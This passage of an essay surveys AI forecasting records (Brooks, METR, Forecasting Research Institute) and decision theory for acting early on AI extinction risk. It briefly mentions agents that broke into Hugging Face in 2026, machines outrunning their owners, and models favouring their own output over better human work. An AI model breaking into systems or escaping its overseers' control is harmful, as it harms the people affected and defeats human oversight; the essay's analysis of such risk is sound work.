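| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build human-level AI are the most optimistic about how soon it will arrive, presumably because few would choose the work if they thought it would take a century. Other AI researchers are more cautious, and only about a quarter of them chose the range that experts supposedly favor.

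AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, also cleaned the data, removing duplicates, survey averages and predictions that weren't about general intelligence, which left 65 predictions. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, but one group had only 13 people and the other 16, so the difference is weak evidence. In the cleaned data, a forecaster's age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait (−0.017), which contradicts the popular joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths because they hope it will save them.

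So the study doesn't show that AI researchers know no more than anybody else, but Brooks can still use it to show that most of the individual dates must be wrong, since they contradict each other. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion, but adds that dates that are individually wrong by decades may still be informative together. It also suggests that published dates lean early. Optimists are more likely to become experts, which might bring the median forward by around two decades, and exciting predictions are more likely to be published, which might bring it forward by somewhat less than a decade more.

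The twenty-year habit is less damning than it looks. Suppose that human-level AI requires one more discovery, and that every year has the same chance *q* of producing it. The median wait is then the number of years *n* for which

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 1/2

If the chance of discovery is 3.4 per cent every year, the median wait is about 20 years. A forecaster who knew this would have been correct to say "about twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000, but would have seemed to learn nothing from the earlier forecasts. The chance of no discovery in three successive 20-year periods is one in eight. Such a run would be some evidence against the 3.4 per cent estimate, but far from enough to show that the forecaster was foolish.

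### Brooks's own dates

Few people have made their forecasts as easy to check as Brooks has, though some of his have no dates. His best-case forecast of a machine with a lizard's intentionality runs until 2044, and it may never be scored, because nobody has a test for that kind of intentionality. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were certainly better than a Roomba at pursuing a goal, but Brooks could reply that people had given them the goal.

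Brooks's 2017 comparison of programs with first-month programming students is easier to judge. He ranked the programs below the students and called them "a long way" from machines that write AI systems better than people do. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that on coding tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). Programs made this progress in nine years, so the gap Brooks described was real but a poor guide to how long it would last.

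In January 2018, Brooks published predictions with dates attached and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows some of his predictions about cars and AI.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: language models, 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Almost certainly right |
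| A driverless taxi to arbitrary addresses in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In a laboratory no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | In use in 2025 | Too optimistic, by his own account |
| An AI system with the ongoing existence of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
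| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

The first row is the strangest success, because Brooks got the year right without knowing what would arrive. He wrote in 2018 that the next big thing would be something already described in published papers, and the paper behind today's language models had appeared six months earlier. Yet Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs" (large language models) and was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he still thought that the next big thing might be a mixture of neural networks and symbolic logic.

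### How to score a driverless taxi

Most of the argument about Brooks's record concerns cars. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million cars on the road the following year that could drive themselves without anyone paying attention. Some people took this to mean a million robot taxis. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis at the end of 2020.

That success led Brooks to a bolder claim in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. He argued that a machine with general human-level intelligence should be able to drive a car, so human-level AI can't arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly over 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that human-level AI must be at least that far away. He had recently answered 2200 in a survey of 18 people whose average answer was 2099,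 and he wished he had said 2300.

The logic is sound if "human-level" includes driving, but the estimate of 30 to 50 years doesn't support the conclusion. One reader found other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phasing-in over 30 to 50. Brooks replied that the early services would not be fully autonomous. He may be right, but a forecast of how long cars will take to spread across a country depends mostly on building and selling them, so it is little help in predicting when a machine will be able to drive one. Brooks himself usually insists on this distinction. A machine could also presumably be dangerous without being able to drive.

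Rodney Brooks's clearest forecasting error came in 2021. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he thought driverless taxis with designated stops were a few years away on the easy grid of streets north of Market Street in San Francisco. Fridman then asked when one would take people between any two points in the city. "Certainly not 10 years from now," Brooks said. "It's going to be longer." South of Market Street, he said, it would be "way longer". But by the beginning of 2025, he was writing that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032.

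Brooks classes this as "hemming and hawing" rather than as a failure. He uses that category when something seems to have arrived early but isn't what everyone had promised. He points out that Waymo relies on three crews. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. The companies don't publish how often the cars need help.

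A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that this is a serious point. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a person a request for confirmation. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests piled up, replies came late, and stationary cars blocked intersections. A human driver would not have needed confirmation. Waymo's cars also don't always go from any point to any other. In August 2026 Brooks wrote that a car would not take him to his house, even after he spent more than twenty minutes on the phone with customer support.

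Even so, it seems fairer to call the 2021 answer wrong. Brooks mentioned the remote staff in the same interview, so he could have included them in the forecast. The question was about taxis without a driver. These have none, and they can replace taxi drivers even if someone in an office occasionally tells the car where to turn.

### The questions Brooks chose

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic. By the middle of the year he had settled seven more ahead of time, leaving 19 open, none of them due before 2030. He made one test harder for himself by counting taxi services like Waymo's, when he had originally meant 50 cities with taxis that needed no remote help. He still expects to be right, because Waymo had five cities in 2025, was aiming for ten in 2026, and would have to reach 50 in 2027 to prove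 him wrong.

Brooks's forecasts have also been far more accurate than those of the people he was arguing with. He collected at least twenty dated promises about self-driving cars that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

But two things flatter his score. A "no earlier than" prediction succeeds if nothing happens, and it goes on succeeding if nothing ever does. His prediction that electric cars would make up 30 per cent of American sales no earlier than 2027 counts as correct, although their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent and he now calls the date wildly optimistic. (To be fair, people told him in 2018 that it was absurdly pessimistic.)

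The choice of questions matters more, because most of the capabilities on his list are physical, such as using hands, climbing stairs, delivering parcels and helping old people out of the bath. Progress on these has been slow. The list has no predictions about when a program would write good software or prove a hard theorem, the areas where progress has been fastest. His record is therefore good evidence about robots and how slowly technologies spread, but weak evidence about what a program running in a data centre will be able to do.

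Brooks writes that he "certainly did not foresee" the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate that he puts at 38 per cent a year.

### Early dates that have passed

The enthusiasts have made more failed forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Two years later, Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but it had not arrived by the end of 2023.

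The early forecasters seem to have been unusually hopeful. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned dataset predicted a wait of less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)^6, or about 1.6 per cent.

However, people who publish predictions are not a fair sample of their field. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them did not expect human-level AI even by 2014. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this survey with ten conducted after 2005, and Michie's gave the third most distant median date. People still quote Simon and Minsky because they were so badly wrong, but rarely mention Michie's respondents, who were much more sensible. The same bias probably affects modern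 predictions, since AI Impacts found that survey respondents tend to give dates about ten years later than similar people who volunteer predictions in public.

### Tournaments and surveys

A forecasting tournament avoids some of these problems, because the organisers choose the questions and everyone must answer with a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute held one between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute later scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

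The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did significantly better than both groups had expected on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

They were also surprised by AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events correctly given a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times, so this result would prove little by itself, but the same people's forecasts were also too low on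 the other tests. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that things will change more slowly than the news suggests, and that assumption may have made their forecasts too low here.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. Both dates assume that it happens this century. Superforecasters gave that an 80 per cent chance, so their median implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2047.

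The panel's short-term forecasts will be easier to check. When the panel answered, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR has since reported that the task length at which models succeed half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80 per cent figure has kept the same pace for the eight months since late April, it should reach about

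1.5 × 2^(8/3.6) ≈ 7 hours

by the end of the year, twice what the panel expected. This is only an extrapolation, and being too slow about 2026 doesn't make the panel wrong about 2047. Some occupations may hold out for decades after software has fallen. But it would be the second time that the institute's forecasters had underestimated AI in the short run.

Surveys of researchers give less stable answers than their precise medians suggest. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks by 2059. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT, the date was 2047. But the 2023 survey also asked the nearly equivalent question of when AI would outperform people in all occupations, and the date was 2116. This 69-year difference between wordings is much larger than the 12-year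 shift between surveys, which followed a year of startling progress.

Individual forecasters also change their dates in response to the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks a group of them, found that in 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a date moved it earlier. According to the same piece, a consistent forecaster should never be able to predict the direction of their next change. For example, a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now.

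Forecasts have been more stable over the long run. According to AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions*, surveys in the years before 2015 mostly put human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. The 2026 panel answered a different question, but its median dates are almost the same. Respondents to the earlier surveys expected human-level AI in about thirty years, and the 2026 panel expects something like it in a little over twenty, so at least among survey respondents, AI no longer stays the same distance in the future.

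### Measuring what machines do now

Researchers can also measure existing machines instead of asking people about the future. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR finds out how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the tasks to a model and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

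A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at tasks of that length about half the time, which does not mean it can replace an employee for 27 hours. If failures are independent, it will complete two such tasks in a row only a quarter of the time. The tasks also have answers that METR can check, unlike much real work, although METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well. At the present rate the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks, but exponential trends can stop, as Brooks illustrated by extrapolating the growth of iPod storage.

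*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on something closer to ordinary work. It gave them freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who had dismissed the technology because of the first figure would have been badly wrong within about a year. But the index covers work that a client can send over the internet and judge when it comes back, so it does not measure how an agent would do in a job where nobody has written down what needs doing.

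Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When staff graded the work against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

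Fable 5.2 is as good as a professional on about four freelance projects in ten and on none of Epoch's tasks. The two results are compatible, because Epoch is a small research group with more exacting standards than a typical client, and a report that is 82 per cent right may still be unpublishable. Anyone who relies only on the Remote Labor Index will overestimate how close AI is to human level, and anyone who relies only on Epoch's pass rate will underestimate it.

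The tests also help assess a company forecast now coming due. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthropic as expecting, by late 2026 or early 2027, systems with intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" that can work on complex tasks for days or weeks. In the post's modest reading, this covers only tasks that a laureate could do in hours or days, which need not include prize-winning discoveries. AI systems have probably met that standard in mathematics. "Most disciplines" looks premature because the best models still select the wrong findings for a report, but a few months remain, and the forecast has already come much closer than Simon's did.

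### A date, a capability and a harm

These forecasts concern timing, capabilities and dangers, and success with one doesn't carry over to the others. Brooks correctly predicted when the next big thing would arrive but had no idea what it would be able to do. The mathematics-olympiad forecasters knew exactly which capability they were predicting but expected it far too late. Wiener described how a fast machine with a badly chosen purpose could ruin its owner, but declined to say when anyone would build one.

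Forecasts of dates have the worst record, and supporters of the too-early argument draw most of their evidence from them. Forecasts of capability are a little better when the capability is specific and near, because tests such as METR's give forecasters the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. Forecasts of harm need further assumptions about who will use the machine, what they will connect it to and whether anyone will be able to stop it. Forecasters cannot build a track record on human extinction, because nobody would survive to score a correct forecast, and success at predicting olympiad medals is weak evidence that someone can predict extinction.

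Forecasters have been wrong about dates in both directions, so we can't correct for their mistakes by moving every new prediction the same way. Someone who knew only about Simon, Minsky and the car executives would sensibly add a few decades to any new prediction, while someone who knew only about the 2022 tournament and San Francisco's taxis would subtract some.

Suppose a person's best guess is that human-level AI is 25 years away, that this is as likely to be too long as too short, and that about two thirds of such guesses are within a factor of two of the truth. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, there is about a 9 per cent chance that human-level AI comes within ten years and about a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than sixty. If the person then reads this history, decides that such guesses are much less reliable, and widens the factor from two to four, those chances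 rise to about 25 per cent and 26 per cent. Brooks is right that people should trust the dates less, but anyone who takes his advice has to give more weight to an early arrival as well as a late one.

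## What follows from not knowing

People still have to decide what to do, however poor the forecasts are. The argument that it is too early to worry needs a rule that ignorance justifies inaction. The economist Tyler Cowen came closer than most people to stating one in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023).

### The plunge and the starship

Cowen argues that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring such change. He adds that nobody is good at predicting where radical changes lead. The first printers had no idea that they were helping to bring about the scientific revolution and the wars of religion, yet he thinks anyone who could rerun history would keep the printing press. Cowen therefore recommends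 "radical agnosticism" rather than a point-by-point answer to predictions of extinction. He treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many.

Cowen also explains why clever people argue themselves into pessimism. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends takes far fewer steps to tell than one in which the world keeps working. The longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, the worse it will look to them. This is a shrewd reason to discount long chains of argument, although Cowen doesn't say by how much.

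The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander looked for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, found three candidates, and tested them on an imagined case in which astronomers have just seen a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

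Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions hardly ever kill everybody, so we should consider the risk very low until somebody produces strong evidence otherwise. But nobody has a base rate for starships, and AI has several that conflict. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming has wiped people out. Alexander writes, however, that a cleverer species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times in human evolution, and has wiped it out every time. Some of the earlier species were probably ancestors rather than victims, but he only needs to show that a rival list exists. The first list suggests a risk of about zero and the second a risk of about 100 per cent. Choosing between them requires an argument, which Cowen doesn't give.

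Counting scenarios doesn't measure the risk of extinction. If extinction is one scenario in a hundred, the count gives it a 1 per cent chance, but anyone can lower that figure by thinking up more harmless aliens, such as missionaries, scientists or travellers who want to buy uranium. The remaining argument is that people should treat the risk from an unproven danger as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

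Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make anything safe, but he barely answers the other half of Cowen's post. Cowen argues for going ahead because there is no "ongoing stasis" option. He thinks the long calm is ending anyway, so Americans who turn AI down may get the upheaval without the benefits, and perhaps a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a pause would bring back the world of 1995. But it depends on several forecasts. Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably and is sure that no international agreement is available, though a thorough agnostic could claim neither.

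They also disagree less about early work than their tone suggests. Cowen favours constructive research on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, but he objects to halting or slowing AI.

Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, after a lot of thought, and says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50 per cent. This rule has the same fault as counting aliens, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing them into "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't kill everyone" gives extinction a 50 per cent chance, but dividing them into AI killing everyone, many people or nobody gives it a third, so total ignorance doesn't support either a high or a low number.

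### When acting now beats waiting

The rough formula for early work, *p* × *L* × *r* > *c*, compares early work with doing nothing. Supporters of the too-early argument usually propose the more sensible option of waiting to act until somebody proves the danger.

Suppose that a precaution costs *C*, and that the danger is real with probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Acting now removes a share *r*₁ of the loss. Waiting for proof removes a share *r*₂, but then people pay *C* only if the danger is real. The expected costs are

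act now: *C* + *p*(1 − *r*₁)*L*

wait: *p*[*C* + (1 − *r*₂)*L*]

so acting now is better when

*p*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)*L* > *C*(1 − *p*)

The left side is the extra loss that early action prevents, and the right side is what it wastes if the danger is imaginary. If *C* is 1, *L* is 1,000, *r*₁ is 10 per cent and *r*₂ is 4 per cent, the condition becomes 60*p* > 1 − *p*, so acting now is better if *p* is above 1/61, or about 1.6 per cent. If the only alternative to acting now were never to act, the threshold would be 1 per cent. Ignoring the option of waiting therefore makes early action look somewhat better than it is.

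The threshold depends heavily on how much a late start can still achieve. In the table, everything except *r*₂ stays the same.

| Share of the loss that waiting still removes | Acting now is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 1.6% |
| 8% | 4.8% |
| 9% | 9.1% |
| 9.9% | 50% |
| 10% | No value below 100% |

In the last row *r*₂ equals *r*₁, so the left side of the condition is zero and waiting is better for every *p* below 1, even if *L* is a billion. If a precaution will work just as well next year, the prospect of human extinction is no reason to take it today, so an argument for urgency based only on the size of the stakes is incomplete. Equally, a sceptic can't conclude from an unknown *p* that we should wait without assuming that little will be lost by waiting. The dispute depends on whether delay makes the precaution less effective.

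Several arguments about AI are about this difference, though the people making them rarely put it that way. Brooks's procession of grumpy machines implies that *r*₂ is close to *r*₁, because weak machines will supply the proof while there is still time to use it. Wiener's machine that outruns its owners is a reason to think *r*₂ is small. If the proof is the catastrophe itself, *r*₂ is zero. But *r*₁ may be close to zero too, as it was for anybody in the 1670s who read Lana's warning and wanted to protect cities from airships. How much early work on AI can achieve has to be judged from evidence and can't be derived from a formula.

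### Which choice is harder to undo?

Economists have a more general way of analysing decisions that can be postponed. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) introduced it. Henry's example was a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

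Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the idea to a choice over two periods. Suppose that building the road now yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, the road will be worth either 100 more than the forest or 80 less, with equal probability. The average is +10, so a planner who uses averages expects 20 from building now and 10 from building later, and builds now. A planner who waits will know the road's value before deciding, and can build in the good case and keep the forest in the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

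Waiting is therefore worth 40 more than the first planner thought. This difference is the option value (or quasi-option value), which the OECD describes as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher shows that, for a simple all-or-nothing choice, this value is never negative and exists only if the decision can wait and waiting brings information. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, wrote that it was still unresolved whether the effect holds under more general assumptions about benefits.

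Irreversibility doesn't always favor early caution about AI, because precautions can be irreversible as well as harm. Pindyck (1998) explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that lasting damage is a reason to act sooner than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend, while money that a policy sinks into equipment nobody can resell is a reason to act later.

In Pindyck's basic model, a government can pay a sunk cost to stop a pollutant whose harm per unit varies unpredictably over time. It should wait until the harm reaches the ordinary break-even level multiplied by

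*γ* / (*γ* − 1)

If the harm has no upward or downward trend, *γ* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/*σ*²), where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *σ* measures how much the harm varies from year to year. With *r* at 4 per cent and *σ* at 20 per cent, *γ* is 2, so the harm must be twice the break-even level before the government should commit itself. If *σ* is larger, the government should wait for an even higher level. Greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait here, which is about the strongest theoretical support the too-early argument could have. The economist Charles Sims adds that in environmental policy the irreversibility of policy costs is often the larger of the two effects.

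In this basic model, however, a government that acts late can still stop the pollution, because no sudden disaster takes away the choice. How far the result applies to AI therefore depends on the decision. Companies that publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) can never recall the copies or, as Bengio notes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), fix a flaw in them, whereas a company that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off. Regulation can also be hard to undo. A government can easily drop a required safety test, but it may find an agency with a large staff hard to close, and it can't bring back patients who died while it delayed a medicine. Option value can therefore count against both publishing the weights and creating the agency.

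### Learning by waiting or by using

The planner in Fisher's forest learns the answer by letting time pass, but that may not work for AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that show up only when people use the technology. If people can stop using it, fast adoption may be the best way to find out, even for someone who expects it to do more harm than good at first.

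Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 40 per cent chance of also doing damage of 3 in each. Universal use in the first period will reveal whether it does this damage, and the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first.

- If people can withdraw a harmful system, adopting it everywhere is worth (1 − 0.4 × 3) + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = **+0.34**.
- If they can't, it is worth (1 − 0.4 × 3) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 3) = **−0.38**.

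People should adopt the system in the first case but not in the second, although the system and the odds are the same. Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. The reasoning does not extend to a harm that leaves nobody to withdraw the system. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the risks as time passes, and they find that adoption should be gradual. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

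Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. Their regulator faces a firm that may know more than it reveals and cares less about public harm than it should. The technology can be scaled up but never down. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however skewed its preferences are within the limits of the model, by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Of the policies that achieve this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

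This is a strong theorem, but it allows only for the regulator's ignorance about the firm. To calculate the cap, the regulator has to start with a probability that the technology is dangerous, and there is no agreed estimate of that probability.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also look back at the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They think the request seems premature in hindsight, because larger systems had not done significant harm by June 2026 and people had learned a great deal from them. What people learned is a good reason, but the lack of harm is a weaker one, because a precaution against a 5 per cent risk will turn out to have been unnecessary 19 times out of 20, even when it was worth taking.

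### The precautionary principle

Diplomats and lawyers have their own rule for acting before there is proof, which comes in weak and strong forms. The best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. This rules out concluding "we should not act" from "we do not know" alone, but it does very little else. Someone still has to show that a particular measure is cost-effective, which requires some idea of *C*, *r*₁ and *r*₂.

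The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The 2023 letter came close to this when it said that laboratories should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes the signatories as following the principle, which it defines as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. That definition falls between the strong and weak forms.

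The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one of the risks and forget the other.

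The same thing happens with a pause in AI. Its supporters can't prove that it won't give the lead to a less careful country, or that nobody will die waiting for a treatment AI would have found. The strong principle therefore forbids the pause as well as the laboratories' continued work. This criticism doesn't apply to the weak form, and Sunstein himself accepted that catastrophic risks may deserve special precautions even when nobody can put a probability on them. But he wanted people to consider the precautions' drawbacks, including any new dangers they create.

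### A low bar for taking a risk seriously

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people keep making an elementary mistake about risk because they lack a slogan to warn them against it. He proposes one in the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which means that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they admit many patients who turn out not to have had heart attacks. Criminal courts set the burden of proof the other way, because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid.

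Price criticizes a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He argues that the editors can't have had the expertise to be as sure as they needed to be, especially when leading researchers such as Russell disagreed with them.

Price's cautionary tale is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets argued that the weather was too cold. A NASA official said he was appalled by their advice, managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded with seven people aboard. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 flights killed their crews, so the engineers'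 figure was much more accurate. This is some evidence that experts can estimate the risk of a rare disaster without a long record. But those engineers knew the shuttle, and Price grants that AI researchers are less familiar with a machine that doesn't exist yet.

Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. It isn't clear what would count as a flight. It might be a year, a new model, or the whole arrival of superintelligence, and these would give very different limits. Nobody could show that a new technology was that safe, so requiring such proof before going ahead would amount to a ban.

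It makes more sense as a threshold for paying attention, which is mostly how Price uses it. In the worked example, if a precaution cost a thousand times less and did as much good, acting now would be better at any *p* above about 1 in 60,000. Cheaper precautions will usually do less good, but it should still take a far lower probability to justify commissioning a study than shutting down an industry.

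### When the experts disagree

Bengio applies similar reasoning to the disagreement among AI researchers, including his own with LeCun. He writes that many of the arguments for not worrying are the intuitions of people who feel certain but have no convincing chain of reasoning. Since the stakes are high and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

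A simple way to decide what to do when experts disagree is to average their probabilities, weighted by how much one trusts each expert. A minister might be 90 per cent sure that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, and give the other 10 per cent to Alexander's estimate. The minister's *p* is then 0.1 × 33 per cent = 3.3 per cent, twice the threshold in the worked example. Even a 5 per cent weight on Alexander's estimate would be just enough to reach the threshold, so someone who thinks the pessimists are almost certainly wrong can still have a reason to act.

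But the person with the highest estimate can strongly influence such an average. Someone certain of doom would need less than 2 per cent of the minister's trust to determine the decision, which gives people an incentive to exaggerate. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent. For a decision that can't wait, the average is still the right number to put into the formula, because the expected cost of each choice rises in a straight line with *p*. But if research could soon show whether the risk was near zero or near a third, the minister might do better to fund it first.

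Bengio writes that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. This requires a further premise, because the same theory recommends waiting whenever *r*₂ equals *r*₁. His premise is that laws, regulatory agencies and treaties take years, if not decades, to set up, and nobody can be sure that human-level AI will take longer. That is a good reason to think governments will lose something by waiting, but it applies less to measures that a company could introduce in an afternoon.

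### Numbers with nothing behind them

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using *p* at all. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or the forecaster's own judgement. Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution is too different to help. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small ones to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

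In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. In the worked example, where the threshold for acting now is 1.6 per cent, the median expert would act now and the median superforecaster would wait. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less.

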